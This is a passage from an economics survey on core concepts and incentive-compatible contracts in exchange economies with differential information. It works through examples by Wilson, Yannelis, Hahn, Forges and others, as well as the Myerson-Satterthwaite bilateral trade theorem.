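To object in state t, a coalition must be able to use its own goods to give its members bundles that they all prefer in that state. Einy and colleagues prove that every ex post core allocation consists of a core allocation chosen separately for each state. If a coalition has an objection in one state, it can propose that its members keep their own goods in all the others. The ex post core is nonempty if every good is available in every state and utilities are continuous, strictly increasing and quasi-concave, meaning that a mixture of two bundles is never worse than the worse of the two.

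The definition uses neither probabilities nor partitions, so the ex post core does not depend on who knew what before the state became public. In Wilson's one-good insurance example, it contains only the allocation in which the traders keep what they own.

Einy and colleagues compare the ex post core with *rational expectations equilibrium*, in which traders learn from market prices as well as from their private information. Each trader uses both to choose the best affordable bundle, and supply equals demand in every state. The resulting allocation is in the ex post core if the prices reveal the state completely, but may not be otherwise.

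They show this with two traders and two equally likely states. Trader 1 owns 2 units of the first good and 4 of the second, and Trader 2 owns 4 and 2. Trader 2 knows the state and always has utility √x + √y. Trader 1 does not know the state, and has utility √x + 2√y in the first state and 2√x + √y in the second. In one equilibrium, both goods always have the same price and each trader consumes 3 units of each. In the first state, this gives Trader 1 a utility of 5.20, less than the 5.41 from keeping the original goods, so Trader 1 would object as soon as the state was public.

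This problem arises because Trader 1 does not know their own utility function. If all traders know their own utility functions and endowments, and their utilities are strictly quasi-concave, every rational expectations equilibrium is a competitive equilibrium in each state, so its allocation is in the ex post core. The rational expectations allocations and the ex post core coincide in an economy with a *continuum* of traders, an idealization in which no individual affects the market. This follows from Aumann's 1964 theorem that the core and the competitive allocations are the same in such an economy under complete information. With finitely many traders, the rational expectations allocations are those that remain in the ex post core however many copies of each trader we add.

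### From pooled information to the ex post core

Traders who negotiate at the interim stage may also reach the ex post core. Einy, Moreno and Shitovitz (2000), in *On the Core of an Economy with Differential Information*, study Wilson's fine core, in which the members of a coalition can pool their information. They prove that in an economy with a continuum of traders, the fine core lies inside the ex post core. They assume that:

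- there are finitely many states, and every good is available in each of them;
- utilities are continuous and strictly increasing, or else increasing and zero whenever a person lacks one of the goods;
- all the traders together could identify the state by pooling what they know.

The proof starts with an allocation outside the ex post core. Some coalition can object to it in some state, but may not know that the state has occurred. A theorem by Karl Vind shows that if any coalition can object in a continuum economy with complete information, an arbitrarily large one can too. Einy and colleagues choose a coalition that leaves out fewer traders than the smallest group with the same information contains, so it includes somebody from every group. Together, its members can identify the state and object at the interim stage. If there were facts that nobody knew, even this coalition might be unable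 to tell when its objection applied.

With finitely many traders, a coalition may be unable to include an informed person without giving up too much. Einy, Moreno and Shitovitz (1998), in *On the Core of an Economy with Differential Information*, a working-paper version, give an example with three traders who each own 60 units of a different good. Everyone's utility is √x + √y + √z. The two states are equally likely, and only Trader 3 knows which has occurred. The proposed allocation gives each trader equal amounts of all three goods:

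| | State 1 | State 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Traders 1 and 2 each receive, of each good | 19 | 13 |
| Trader 3 receives, of each good | 22 | 34 |
| Utility of Trader 1 or 2 | 13.08 | 10.82 |
| Their utility if they trade only with each other | 10.95 | 10.95 |

In state 2, Traders 1 and 2 would do better on their own, so the allocation is not in the ex post core. But they don't know the state, and the allocation gives them an expected utility of 11.95, so they don't object at the interim stage. Trader 3 could tell them the state but has no reason to join an objection, and the allocation is in the fine core.

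Adding a second copy of each trader makes an objection possible. In state 2, the four uninformed traders can join with one informed trader and give that trader 35 units of each good instead of 34. This leaves each uninformed trader with 21.25 units of each of the first two goods and 6.25 of the third, which raises their utility from 10.82 to 11.72. If delivery is ex post, the coalition can deter the informed trader from announcing state 2 when the state is really 1 by making its agreement apply only in state 2. A trader who lied would then be left with 60 units of a single good, for a utility of 7.75 instead of 14.07.

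Bhowmik and Cao (2017), in *Ex-post Core, Fine Core and Rational Expectations Equilibrium Allocations*, extend the inclusion to economies with a continuum of small traders and at least two large traders, provided the large traders are all alike. They also show that with infinitely many states, the ex post core can contain allocations that are not rational expectations equilibria. Their example changes the consumption of at most one negligible trader in each state, so the difference has little economic effect.

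At the interim stage, traders may object to an allocation in the ex post core, even in a large economy. Another example by Einy and colleagues has two goods, two states and three equally large groups of traders, all with utility √(xy). Each trader in the first group always owns 4 units of the first good, and each trader in the second group always owns 4 units of the second. Neither group knows the state. The third group knows it, and each of its traders owns 4 units of the first good in state 1 or of the second good in state 2. The ex post core contains a single allocation, which gives traders in the first two groups a utility of 1.41 in the state where their own good is plentiful and 2.83 in the other. Each of these two groups assigns probability 2/3 to the state that is worse for it, and so expects 1.89. The two groups can guarantee themselves 2 by trading only with each other, so they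 object to the allocation and the fine core is empty. Their objection depends on their different priors. If both groups considered the states equally likely, they would expect 2.12 from the ex post core allocation and would prefer to keep it.

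## Delivery before the state is known to all

When parties carry out a contract at the interim stage, each knows only their own type, and no enforcer can observe the state. A party may be unable to tell what is due, and a party who can tell may lie about it. Pronin (2008), in *Differential Information Economies and Incomplete Markets*, imagines a promise to deliver an ice-cream cone on a certain day if the weather in Bergen is sunny. If only the provider can check the weather, the provider can keep the cone and say it rained. If neither party can check, they cannot tell whether the cone is due.

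Pronin adds that each part of a contract can depend only on what the parties know when they perform it. If the recipient pays a month in advance, the payment cannot depend on the weather, even if everyone learns the weather later. The buyer could take the van before the inspection for €2,000 and pay another €3,000 afterwards if the gearbox turns out to be good. The handover has to be the same in every state, but the second payment can depend on the gearbox.

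Theorists model early delivery in two ways. Some require measurability, so that each party's own information determines what that party gives and receives. Others let the contract depend on the parties' reports and require incentive compatibility, so that no party gains by lying.

### Contracts that each party can check alone

The economist Roy Radner brought private information into the theory of competitive markets in 1968 by giving each trader a partition and requiring trades to be measurable. In the notation of types, which Hahn and Yannelis (1997), in *Efficiency and incentive compatibility in differential information economies*, use for comparison with Harsanyi's model, an allocation x is measurable if, for every player i,

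xᵢ(tᵢ, t₋ᵢ) = xᵢ(tᵢ, t′₋ᵢ) for every tᵢ, t₋ᵢ and t′₋ᵢ.

Player i's consumption can depend on player i's type but not on anyone else's. If traders know their own endowments, the same restriction applies to the *net trade* zᵢ = xᵢ − eᵢ, which is what a trader receives minus what the trader hands over.

This requirement is strict when there are two traders and they waste nothing. In every state, z₁(t) + z₂(t) = 0, so trader 1's net trade is the negative of trader 2's and must be constant on every cell of both traders' partitions. Any two states in a smallest common-knowledge event are connected by a chain of states in which at least one trader cannot tell each state from the next, so the trade must be constant on each of these events.

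In the van example, the smallest common-knowledge event contains all four states, so a measurable contract must set a single price and have the van change hands in every state or in none.

Adding traders does not help if every combination of types is possible. Suppose many farmers each know only their own harvest. If one farmer's harvest changes, the others cannot tell, so their net trades stay the same. Net trades add up to zero, so the first farmer's stays the same too. We can get from any state to any other by changing one harvest at a time, so no farmer can receive more after a bad harvest than after a good one. Leonidas Koutsougeras and Nicholas Yannelis proved a related result in 1993 about the private core, the solution concept that Yannelis built on measurability. They showed that traders with independent information about a single good do not trade at all in the private core.

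### Contracts that depend on reports

If the parties can send reports when they carry out the contract, each can learn from the others what is due. The contract then has to give them a reason to report truthfully. Suppose player i has type tᵢ but reports t′ᵢ, while everyone else is truthful. In the notation of Forges and Serrano, adapted slightly, this player expects

Uᵢ(x, t′ᵢ | tᵢ) = Σ p(t₋ᵢ | tᵢ) uᵢ(xᵢ(t′ᵢ, t₋ᵢ), t), summing over every t₋ᵢ.

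The false report changes what the player receives, but the player still values it according to the true state t. The allocation is incentive compatible if

Uᵢ(x | tᵢ) ≥ Uᵢ(x, t′ᵢ | tᵢ) for every player i and all types tᵢ and t′ᵢ.

Forges and Serrano assume that endowments do not vary with the state. If endowments do vary, an agent who misreports their type keeps their true endowment and makes the net trade meant for the reported type. We then replace xᵢ(t′ᵢ, t₋ᵢ) in the formula with eᵢ(t) + zᵢ(t′ᵢ, t₋ᵢ).

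The parties could use a more elaborate procedure, such as several rounds of offers. The *revelation principle* lets an analyst ignore such procedures when working out which outcomes are possible. The principle is that for any equilibrium of any mechanism, there is an incentive-compatible contract in which the players report only their types and the outcome in each state is the same as in that equilibrium.

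To see why, let σᵢ(tᵢ) be what type tᵢ does in the equilibrium, and let g be the rule that turns the players' actions into an outcome. The new contract is x(t) = g(σ₁(t₁), …, σₙ(tₙ)), as if a mediator asked for the players' types and then acted for them. Reporting t′ᵢ has the same effect as imitating type t′ᵢ in the original mechanism. Nobody gained from such imitation in the original equilibrium, so nobody gains from lying under the new contract. The argument assumes that the parties can commit to the rule. It shows that truth-telling is an equilibrium of the new contract, but the contract may have others.

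### What measurability rules out

Even an offer to sell at a fixed price can violate measurability. Suppose everyone knows that the gearbox is good, so the van is worth €4,000 to the seller. Only the buyer knows whether the van is worth €9,000 or €3,000 to her, and the two values are equally likely. The seller cannot tell these two states apart, so under a measurable contract he must sell in both or in neither. At the interim stage, no price for a sale in both states is acceptable to everyone, because the seller wants at least €4,000 and a low-value buyer will pay at most €3,000.

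The seller could instead name a price of €6,000 and let the buyer decide. A buyer with the high value gains €3,000 by buying, and one with the low value would lose €3,000, so each has reason to act on her true value and the contract is incentive compatible. It is also better ex ante than a sale in both states, because selling only to a high-value buyer creates a gain of €5,000 half the time, or €2,500 on average, compared with €2,000 for selling in both.

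Hahn and Yannelis describe an economy in which two traders can vary how much they exchange. Trader 1 owns 10 units of one good. Trader 2 owns 8 units of another good in state 1 and 10 units in state 2, and only trader 2 knows the state. The states are equally likely, and both traders have utility √(xy). Hahn and Yannelis consider dividing both goods equally in each state. The table compares this division with a constant trade and with a contract that depends on trader 2's report.

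| Contract | State | Trader 2 gives | Trader 2 receives | Trader 1's utility | Trader 2's utility | Trader 2's utility from lying |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal division | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4.472 | 4.472 | 3.873 |
| | 2 | 5 | 5 | 5.000 | 5.000 | 5.477 |
| Constant trade | 1 | 4.5 | 5 | 4.743 | 4.183 | 4.183 |
| | 2 | 4.5 | 5 | 4.743 | 5.244 | 5.244 |
| Trade based on report | 1 | 4.1 | 4.5 | 4.749 | 4.189 | 4.131 |
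| | 2 | 4.75 | 5.25 | 4.750 | 5.250 | 5.153 |

Equal division fails because, in state 2, trader 2 would claim to own 8 units and keep an extra unit. Unlike the constant trade, the trade based on the report violates measurability, but it is incentive compatible and gives both traders a little more utility in both states.

No other constant trade could do this. At the constant trade in the table, trader 1 would part with a little more of the first good for 0.9 units of the second per unit given up. Trader 2 would give only 0.7 units in state 1 but 1.1 in state 2. Both would therefore like to trade less in state 1 and more in state 2, which the contract based on the report allows.

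Trader 2 tells the truth because the two types prefer different exchanges. Such a difference is harder to arrange with a single good, because every type wants as much of it as possible. Hahn and Yannelis cite a 1994 result by Stefan Krasa and Yannelis that with one good, measurability is necessary and sufficient to deter lies by individuals and coalitions. So the contracts that measurability needlessly excludes are mainly ones that exchange several goods, or goods for money.

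### Do the two conditions go together?

Askoura argues that theorists should either impose both measurability and incentive compatibility or drop both. Neither condition applies if everyone knows the state by delivery, as when the van changes hands after the inspection. Askoura's interim core covers this case. For delivery at the interim stage, Askoura requires measurability and assumes honest reporting.

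The sale at a fixed price is a counterexample to the second half of this claim. When the buyer accepts or refuses, the seller learns whether to hand over the van. Because of this communication, the contract no longer has to be measurable with respect to what the seller knew beforehand. It must still be incentive compatible, because the seller has learned only what the buyer chose to reveal.

Measurability often makes a separate condition against individual lies unnecessary. Hahn and Yannelis prove that every measurable allocation is incentive compatible if the traders know their endowments and waste nothing. Suppose one trader reports a false state that the others cannot distinguish from the true one. Because the allocation is measurable, the others' net trades are the same in both states. All net trades add up to zero, so the liar's net trade is also the same and the lie has no effect.

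The result can fail if the traders may throw goods away. Suppose there is one good and each trader sees only their own endowment:

| | State a | State b | State c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trader 1 | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Trader 2 | 20 | 0 | 20 |

The traders might each agree to give up 4 units when they own 20 and to receive 4 when they own nothing. In state a, each gives up 4 units, and they throw all 8 away. Both parts of the contract are measurable. But in state a, trader 1 can claim to own nothing. Trader 2 cannot tell a from c and will hand over 4 units, so trader 1 consumes 24 units instead of 16. Truthful reporting therefore has to be a separate requirement if a contract wastes goods.

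### Waiting for a state that nobody can verify

Delaying delivery solves the reporting problem only if an enforcer learns something useful in the meantime. An inspection can reveal the condition of a gearbox but not how much the buyer values the van. Suppose the van is worth either €9,000 or €5,000 to the buyer, and the contract sets a price of €6,500 if the buyer reports the high value and €4,500 if the buyer reports the low one. A buyer with the high value can save €2,000 by reporting the low one, whether delivery is today or next month.

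*Incomplete Information, Incentive Compatibility and the Core* (Vohra, 1997) studies contracts that are delivered before all players know the state. The players may communicate their private information, but nobody can verify the true state, so they can enforce only incentive-compatible contracts. Vohra adds this restriction to Wilson's coarse core.

What the parties know and what the enforcer can observe by delivery therefore have separate effects:

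| Situation at delivery | Is measurability needed? | Is incentive compatibility needed? |
|---|---|---|
| Each party knows only their own type and they cannot communicate | Yes | Measurability ensures it for individuals if nothing is wasted |
| Each party knows only their own type but can send reports | No | Yes |
| All parties know the state but the enforcer cannot observe it | No | Yes, although comparing reports can make it easier to satisfy |
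| The enforcer can observe the state | No | No |

In the third case, the parties can rely on fines for conflicting reports only if they will not renegotiate. An enforcer who observes the state only after delivery can still help by punishing lies then. The seller would not call a worn gearbox good to earn an extra €3,000 if the enforcer could collect a larger fine after the inspection.

### The private core

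Yannelis (1990), in *The Core of an Economy with Differential Information*, a working paper published as an article the following year, used measurability to define a core for traders who do not pool their information. An allocation x is in the *private core* if it satisfies three conditions:

- Each xᵢ is measurable for trader i.
- Σ xᵢ(t) = Σ eᵢ(t) in every state, summing over all traders.
- No coalition S can give its members measurable plans yᵢ that they all prefer, with Σ yᵢ(t) = Σ eᵢ(t) in every state, summing over the members of S.

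In Yannelis's original definition of the private core, an objection must raise every member's interim expected utility in every state, apart from states of probability zero. Allen and Yannelis also give a version that compares ex ante expected utilities. In both, each member of an objecting coalition only needs to be able to check their own part of the plan. Yannelis's version of Wilson's coarse core allows fewer objections, because a coalition can use only information that all its members share. The private core therefore lies inside that coarse core.

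The two traders who owned 20 units or nothing can insure each other without waste if a third trader joins them. Trader 3 owns nothing but can tell state a from the other two. Suppose the states are equally likely and everyone has utility √x. Allen and Yannelis give this allocation in the ex ante private core:

| | State a | State b | State c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trader 1 | 16 | 16 | 4 |
| Trader 2 | 16 | 4 | 16 |
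| Trader 3 | 8 | 0 | 0 |

Trader 3 receives the 8 units that the other two threw away in the earlier contract. Traders 1 and 2 each raise their expected utility from 2.98 to 3.33. They would not gain by reducing the 4-unit transfer so that trader 3 receives less. If each gives up k units when they own 20 and receives k when they own nothing, their expected utility is (2√(20 − k) + √k)/3, which is highest at k = 4.

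Trader 3 also prevents the lie that spoiled the earlier contract, because trader 3 would notice if trader 1 claimed in state a that the state was c. The two could lie together, but they would gain nothing, because they jointly receive 4 units from trader 2 in either state.

Allen and Yannelis see the private core's ability to reward trader 3 for information as an advantage. In a competitive market, trader 3 would get nothing, having no goods to sell. If trader 3 could not distinguish any of the states, the private core would contain only the original endowments. But if there were a fourth trader identical to the third, any division of the 8 units between them would be in the private core, even one that gives all 8 to one of them.

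The allocation also depends on signing ex ante. At the interim stage, a trader who owns 20 units would refuse to give up 4. Hahn and Yannelis prove more generally that when there is one good and each trader knows their own endowment, the only measurable allocation acceptable to every type is the original one. Each type must consume at least what they own, which leaves nothing extra for anyone. Wilson's three traders could insure each other at the interim stage because some did not know their endowments and delivery was ex post.

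### Existence and resistance to lies

Yannelis proves that the private core is nonempty if each trader's set of possible consumption bundles is closed, convex and suitably bounded, and utilities are continuous and quasi-concave. Koutsougeras and Yannelis later state the theorem for concave utilities, which describe people who do not like risk. The stronger assumption matters because averaging functions preserves concavity but need not preserve quasi-concavity.

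With finitely many states, the proof treats a trader's measurable plan as an ordinary bundle. Trader 1's plan, for example, consists of one amount to consume when owning 20 units and another when owning nothing. A mixture of two measurable plans is also measurable, so the set of plans is convex. Herbert Scarf's 1967 theorem on the existence of the core then applies. Yannelis extends the result to infinitely many states.

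The interim version of the theorem depends on the demanding definition of an objection. Hahn and Yannelis consider a stronger test, which an allocation fails if all the traders prefer some measurable alternative in even one state. They give an example of an economy with two traders and two states in which no measurable allocation both passes this test and is acceptable to every type. A constant trade cannot suit both states when the informed trader values the goods differently in each.

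Koutsougeras and Yannelis also ask whether groups can profit by lying. With one good, they find that no coalition can gain by reporting a false state that outsiders cannot distinguish from the true one, provided the allocation is measurable and wastes nothing. With several goods, they prove a weaker result for the private core, that no coalition can gain by lying about an event that all its members know has occurred. Outsiders' net trades do not change when the coalition lies, so its members can gain only by trading differently among themselves. If they could all gain in that way, they could have improved the original contract.

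Measurability alone does not rule out every lie by a coalition when there are several goods, although Allen and Yannelis state the implication without this qualification. In an example by Hahn and Yannelis, traders 2 and 3 falsely report a state in which they would make a different exchange with each other. The lie raises trader 2's utility from 3.87 to 4 and trader 3's from 1.73 to 2, and leaves trader 1's bundle unchanged. The weaker result does not cover this lie because trader 2 does not know exactly which state has occurred.

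### Is measurability a reasonable restriction?

The main objection to the private core is that it excludes useful contracts such as the sale at a fixed price. Traders who can communicate at delivery have no obvious reason to avoid such contracts. Bochet (2003), in *Switching from Complete to Incomplete Information*, examined the equilibria of a trading mechanism and found that measurability restrictions do not arise from the traders' strategic behaviour, so a theorist who imposes them needs another justification.

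Allen and Yannelis reply that ordinary incentive compatibility deters only individual lies, which is not enough for contracts among many people. In their example, trader 1 cannot tell any of the states apart, while traders 2 and 3 both know when state c has occurred. Neither can misreport c alone, because the other's report would expose the lie. But if both report state b, trader 1 receives 5 units of one good and 2.5 of the other, instead of 6.25 and 3.75. By sharing the goods they withhold, traders 2 and 3 raise their utilities from 1.25 to 2 and from 12.5 to 13. Measurability would have required trader 1's bundle to be the same in both states.

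Defenders of measurability can also argue that existence is harder to guarantee without it. When Hahn and Yannelis replace measurability with incentive compatibility, their proof that efficient contracts exist requires linear utilities, which rules out risk aversion. According to Forges and Serrano, the ex ante core with incentive constraints can be empty even when traders can transfer utility through money.

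These replies explain why measurability is convenient, but they do not show that people would limit themselves to measurable contracts. A theorist worried about lies by coalitions can directly require that contracts withstand them, and the sale at a fixed price would meet that requirement. The restriction to measurable contracts is easier to defend when the parties cannot communicate at delivery, or when they trade only one good and coalitions can coordinate their lies.

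## Negotiation before anyone is informed

At the ex ante stage, each player compares contracts by a single number, their expected utility. Offers cannot reveal private information because nobody has any yet. Each coalition therefore has a well-defined set of expected utilities it can secure for its members, and the ordinary definition of the core applies.

Forges, Mertens and Vohra (2002), in *The Ex Ante Incentive Compatible Core in the Absence of Wealth Effects*, contrast this with the interim stage, where it is unclear who the players are because each type of a person might count as a separate player. They add that in an exchange economy, what a coalition can secure does not depend on guesses about outsiders, because its members can keep their goods and information to themselves and carry out their own contract. The worst outsiders can do is refuse to trade. For games in which outsiders'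 actions also matter, Forges and Serrano list the right definition of the ex ante core as an open question.

### Goods that differ by state

If an enforcer can observe the state at delivery, the parties can treat the same good in different states as different goods. For example, an umbrella delivered if it rains is a different good from an umbrella delivered if it stays dry. With l goods and m states there are l × m such *contingent goods*, and ex ante expected utility is an ordinary utility function over bundles of them. Economists call this an *Arrow-Debreu economy*, after Kenneth Arrow and Gérard Debreu.

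The standard results about the core then carry over. If the traders' utilities are concave, the core is nonempty, and it contains every allocation that the traders could reach by buying and selling contingent goods at market-clearing prices. Debreu and Herbert Scarf proved in 1963 that the core shrinks toward just these allocations as we add copies of each trader.

In Wilson's example, three traders own 5, 3 and 1 units in an order that depends on the state. Every efficient contract gives each trader the same amount in all three states, and the three amounts add up to 9. Any two traders together own 8, 6 or 4 units, depending on the state. With logarithmic utility, this is worth as much to them as having 5.77 units (the cube root of 8 × 6 × 4) to divide in every state. They object if the contract gives them less than that together, which happens when the third trader gets more than 3.23.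 The core therefore contains every efficient contract in which nobody gets more than 3.23 units, and one trader may get as little as 2.54.

Adding a second copy of each trader, who owns the same amounts in the same states, narrows the range for each trader from 2.54–3.23 to 2.89–3.09. Any five of the six traders together own 13, 15 or 17 units, depending on the state, which is worth as much to them as 14.91 in every state. They therefore object if the sixth gets more than 18 − 14.91 = 3.09. Both copies of one trader can also join one copy of each of the others, and this coalition objects if those two copies get less than 2.89 each. With more copies, the range closes in on 3, the amount each trader would buy in a market where claims on the three states have equal prices.

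### A sale agreed before either side knows its value

If nobody can verify the players' types at delivery, the contract must also be incentive compatible. For example, suppose an object is worth c to a seller and v to a buyer, where c and v are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. Each party will learn only their own value, and both care only about expected money. The object should change hands whenever v exceeds c. This happens half the time, with an average gain of 1/3, so the expected surplus is 1/6.

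Claude d'Aspremont and Louis-André Gérard-Varet showed in 1979 that parties who sign a contract ex ante can obtain the whole surplus if each party bears the expected effect of its report on the other.

- A buyer who reports v takes the object from every seller whose cost is below v. This costs the seller ∫₀ᵛ c dc = v²/2 on average, so the buyer pays v²/2.
- A seller who reports c hands the object to every buyer whose value is above c. This is worth ∫ v dv, taken from c to 1, or (1 − c²)/2, to the buyer on average, so the buyer pays the seller this amount too.

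A buyer with value v who reports r gets the object with probability r and expects

vr − r²/2 − 1/3,

where 1/3 is the average of the payment that depends on the seller's report. The buyer cannot influence that payment, and the rest is largest at r = v. A seller with cost c who reports s parts with the object with probability 1 − s and expects

(1 − s²)/2 − c(1 − s) + 1/6,

which is largest at s = c. Both therefore report truthfully, and the object goes to whoever values it more.

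So far the seller expects 1/3 ex ante and the buyer expects −1/6, so the buyer would not sign. If the seller returns a fixed 1/4, nobody's incentives change and each side expects 1/12. Any fixed amount between 1/6 and 1/3 would leave both willing to sign, so the parties can divide the surplus as they like.

The buyer's net payment is 1/4 + (v² − c²)/2, whether or not a sale takes place. A buyer with a value of 0.4 who faces a seller with a cost of 0.5 pays 0.205 and receives nothing. Satterthwaite and coauthors compare an efficient mechanism for traders with correlated values to an ordinary double auction. They object to such losses and to the fact that the payments depend on what the traders believe about each other, which a designer would have to know.

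The method works for any number of players if their types are independent and each player's value for every outcome depends only on their own type. Each player receives a payment equal to the expected benefit that their report brings to the others, who fund it in equal shares. The amount a player pays towards the others' payments does not depend on their own report, so it does not affect their incentives.

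### The same sale at the interim stage

Once they know their types, the buyer expects v²/2 − 1/12 from this contract and the seller expects (1 − c)²/2 − 1/12. Buyers with a value below about 0.41 and sellers with a cost above about 0.59 therefore expect to lose. If they could still quit, 41% of each would, and both parties would stay only 35% of the time. A different fixed repayment would only shift the loss from one side to the other.

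No other contract solves the problem. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, consider a buyer and a seller whose values are independent, with continuous and positive densities on two intervals that overlap. They prove that no mechanism can satisfy all of these conditions:

- The object changes hands exactly when the buyer values it more.
- Both parties have reason to report truthfully.
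- Every type of each party expects at least as much as without the contract.
- No outsider contributes money.

The uniform case shows how the proof works. Let P(v) be the probability that a buyer with value v gets the object, and U(v) the buyer's expected gain. This buyer could imitate one with value v′ and gain U(v′) + (v − v′)P(v′), so truthful reporting requires

U(v) ≥ U(v′) + (v − v′)P(v′).

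The same condition holds with v and v′ exchanged. Together, the two conditions imply that U rises at the rate P(v). If trade is efficient, P(v) = v, so U(v) = U(0) + v²/2. For the seller, the same reasoning gives an expected gain of W(c) = W(1) + (1 − c)²/2.

Averaged over all types, the buyer's gain is U(0) + 1/6 and the seller's is W(1) + 1/6. The two must add up to the surplus of 1/6, which leaves

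U(0) + W(1) = −1/6.

At least one of the least eager types, the buyer with value 0 or the seller with cost 1, must therefore expect a loss. To prevent this, an outsider would have to contribute 1/6 on average, which equals the average gain from trade. For other distributions, the required subsidy is the integral of F(x)(1 − G(x)) from the lowest possible value to the highest possible cost, where F(x) is the probability that the cost is below x and G(x) is the probability that the value is below x.

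The proof assumes only that the budget balances on average, so letting a bank cover deficits in some states with surpluses from others would not help. Wang (2022) states the budget condition in this weaker, ex ante form in a reading list on bilateral trade, with the participation condition at the interim stage.

### How much trade remains possible

At the interim stage, the best contract excludes the trades with the smallest gains. A trade between a buyer with value v and a seller with cost c adds v − c to the surplus. But buyers with higher values could imitate this buyer, and sellers with lower costs could imitate this seller, so the contract has to leave them enough of the surplus to stay honest. Averaged over types, this takes 1 − v for the buyers and c for the sellers, or 1 − (v − c) in total. The surplus covers these amounts, and no type has to lose, as long as the trades that take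 place have an average gain of at least 1/2.

With efficient trade, the average gain per trade is only 1/3. If the parties trade only when the gain exceeds some threshold k, the average rises to k + (1 − k)/3, which reaches 1/2 at k = 1/4. The parties should therefore trade only if v exceeds c by at least 1/4. The expected surplus is then 9/64, or 84% of the surplus from efficient trade.

A simple procedure can achieve this. Each side writes down a price, and if the buyer's is at least as high as the seller's, they trade at the price halfway between them. Kalyan Chatterjee and William Samuelson studied this procedure in 1983. In one equilibrium, the buyer offers 2v/3 + 1/12 and the seller asks for 2c/3 + 1/4 whenever a trade is possible, so they trade exactly when v − c is at least 1/4.

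The parties could also fix a price of 1/2 and trade only if both want to. No type can lose, and neither party has to report anything. But they trade only a quarter of the time, for an expected surplus of 1/8. *The Gains from Trade Under Fixed Price Mechanisms* (McAfee, 2007) shows that when the seller's median cost is below the buyer's median value, some fixed price achieves at least half of the possible gains.

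If the parties wait until both know v and c, they can bargain with complete information. They trade whenever v exceeds c and can split each gain equally, so each again expects 1/12 and no type loses.

| Negotiation date | When the object changes hands | Expected surplus |
|---|---|---|
| Ex ante | v > c | 1/6, or 0.167 |
| Interim, at best | v ≥ c + 1/4 | 9/64, or 0.141 |
| Ex post | v > c | 1/6, or 0.167 |

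The buyer and seller lose surplus only if they negotiate at the interim stage. They are risk-neutral and have no need for insurance, so they lose nothing by waiting until the ex post stage, provided that each then learns the other's value. In Wilson's insurance example, waiting until the ex post stage was worst, because traders who know the state have no risk left to share.

The result also depends on the theorem's assumption that an extra unit of money is worth the same to the parties however much they have. Garratt and Pycia find in *Efficient Bilateral Trade* that privately informed parties can trade efficiently if they are sufficiently risk-averse, if wealth affects their valuations strongly enough, or if their utility does not depend too much on their private information.

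### Coalitions that must rely on reports

Suppose that each coalition S can choose any mechanism that uses only its members' goods and reports. S has an objection to a mechanism for all the players if S can choose an incentive-compatible mechanism that gives every member of S higher ex ante expected utility. An incentive-compatible mechanism for all the players is in the *ex ante incentive compatible core* if no coalition has an objection to it.

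If the players can transfer any amount of money, and their utility is the value of their goods plus their money, one number describes each coalition. Let v\*(S) be the largest total expected utility that S can achieve with an incentive-compatible mechanism. A list of expected utilities u₁, …, uₙ is in the core if

- Σ uᵢ = v\*(N), summing over the set N of all players, and
- Σ uᵢ ≥ v\*(S) for every coalition S, summing over its members.

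If we count only gains from trade, v\* is 1/6 for the buyer and seller together and zero for each alone. The core therefore contains every division of 1/6 in which neither side loses.

The mechanisms may use lotteries and throw goods away. Waste led to lying in the earlier example of two traders who owned 20 units or nothing, but Forges and colleagues show that it can also prevent lying. In their example, two people share one unit of a good and have no money to transfer. The unit is worth 2 to a person of high type and 1 to a person of low type. Both are high with probability 1/7, and otherwise one is high and the other low, with each order equally likely. One mechanism gives the unit to the high type if the reports differ, destroys it if both report high, and splits it if both report low. A low type knows that the other person is high, and would gain nothing by also claiming to be high because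 the unit would be destroyed. The mechanism gives the two a total expected utility of 12/7. If it could not destroy the good, at least one of them would get some of it after two high reports. Low types could then gain by lying, and preventing this would reduce the total to at most 11/7.

### When money is enough

Let v(S) be what a coalition could achieve if nobody could lie. Without incentive constraints, the core is nonempty under the usual assumptions. If all the players together can find truthful mechanisms that lose nothing, so that v\*(N) = v(N), every division in that core remains available. Objecting coalitions still face incentive constraints, so they can do no better than before. Forges and colleagues use this argument to show that the ex ante incentive compatible core is nonempty in several cases:

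- The players' types are independent and each knows how much they value every bundle, so the transfers of d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet apply.
- Each player has at most two types and knows how much they value every bundle.
- Each player owns different goods when of different types.
- The players' types are correlated in such a way that transfers can give every player a strict reason to be truthful, which is typical with three or more players if none is fully informed.

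The third case relies on deposits. A player who claims to own certain goods has to hand them over as collateral, so no player can pretend to be richer than they are. The contract can then stop players from hiding wealth by paying a large enough bonus for reporting more of it. Almost any small change in the endowments makes them differ between types, so Forges and colleagues describe the core as generically nonempty.

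*The Ex Ante Incentive Compatible Core in Exchange Economies* (Forges, 2007) illustrates the use of correlation with two sellers and two buyers in an area infested with termites. Each seller will learn whether their own house is sound. Each house is sound with probability 1/2, and the two houses are in the same condition with probability 3/4. A sound house is worth 12 to its seller and 20 to either buyer, and a damaged one is worth 9 to its seller and nothing to a buyer. Each buyer needs only one house.

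One seller and one buyer on their own cannot gain from trade. Any contract that sells a sound house must sell a damaged one at least as often, since the owner of a damaged house is more eager to sell. They would gain 8 half the time and lose 9 the other half. All four together can compare the sellers' reports. Suppose each buyer pays one of the sellers as follows:

| Seller's report | Other seller's report | House sold? | Payment |
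|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | Sound | Yes | 15.5 |
| Sound | Damaged | Yes | 9.5 |
| Damaged | Either | No | 2 |

A seller with a sound house expects the other seller to report "sound" with probability 3/4. Reporting "sound" then brings an expected payment of 14 and a gain of 2, the same gain as reporting "damaged". A seller with a damaged house expects the other to report "sound" with probability only 1/4. Falsely reporting "sound" would bring this seller an expected payment of 11 for a house worth 9, which is also a gain of 2. Neither seller gains by lying, only sound houses change hands, and each of the four people expects a gain of 2. No coalition can improve on this outcome for all its members.

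In this example, the parties could also sign at the interim stage, because both types of seller expect 2 and the buyers learn nothing new. Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem does not apply, since the sellers' types are correlated and the buyers have no private information.

The core can be nonempty even without money. Forges also shows that it is nonempty when people exchange indivisible items such as houses, if each person owns at most one and has a use for only one. With divisible goods, it is nonempty if each good has a single original owner and each person's value for one good does not depend on their other goods.

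### An economy with an empty core

Forges, Mertens and Vohra also give an example in which the core is empty, even though the players can transfer money, use lotteries and throw goods away. Trader 1 owns one unit of good A, trader 2 owns two units of B, and trader 3 owns two units of C. There are two equally likely states, and only trader 1 will learn which has occurred. The table gives the values of the goods in one version of the example.

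| | State 1 | State 2 |
|---|---|---|
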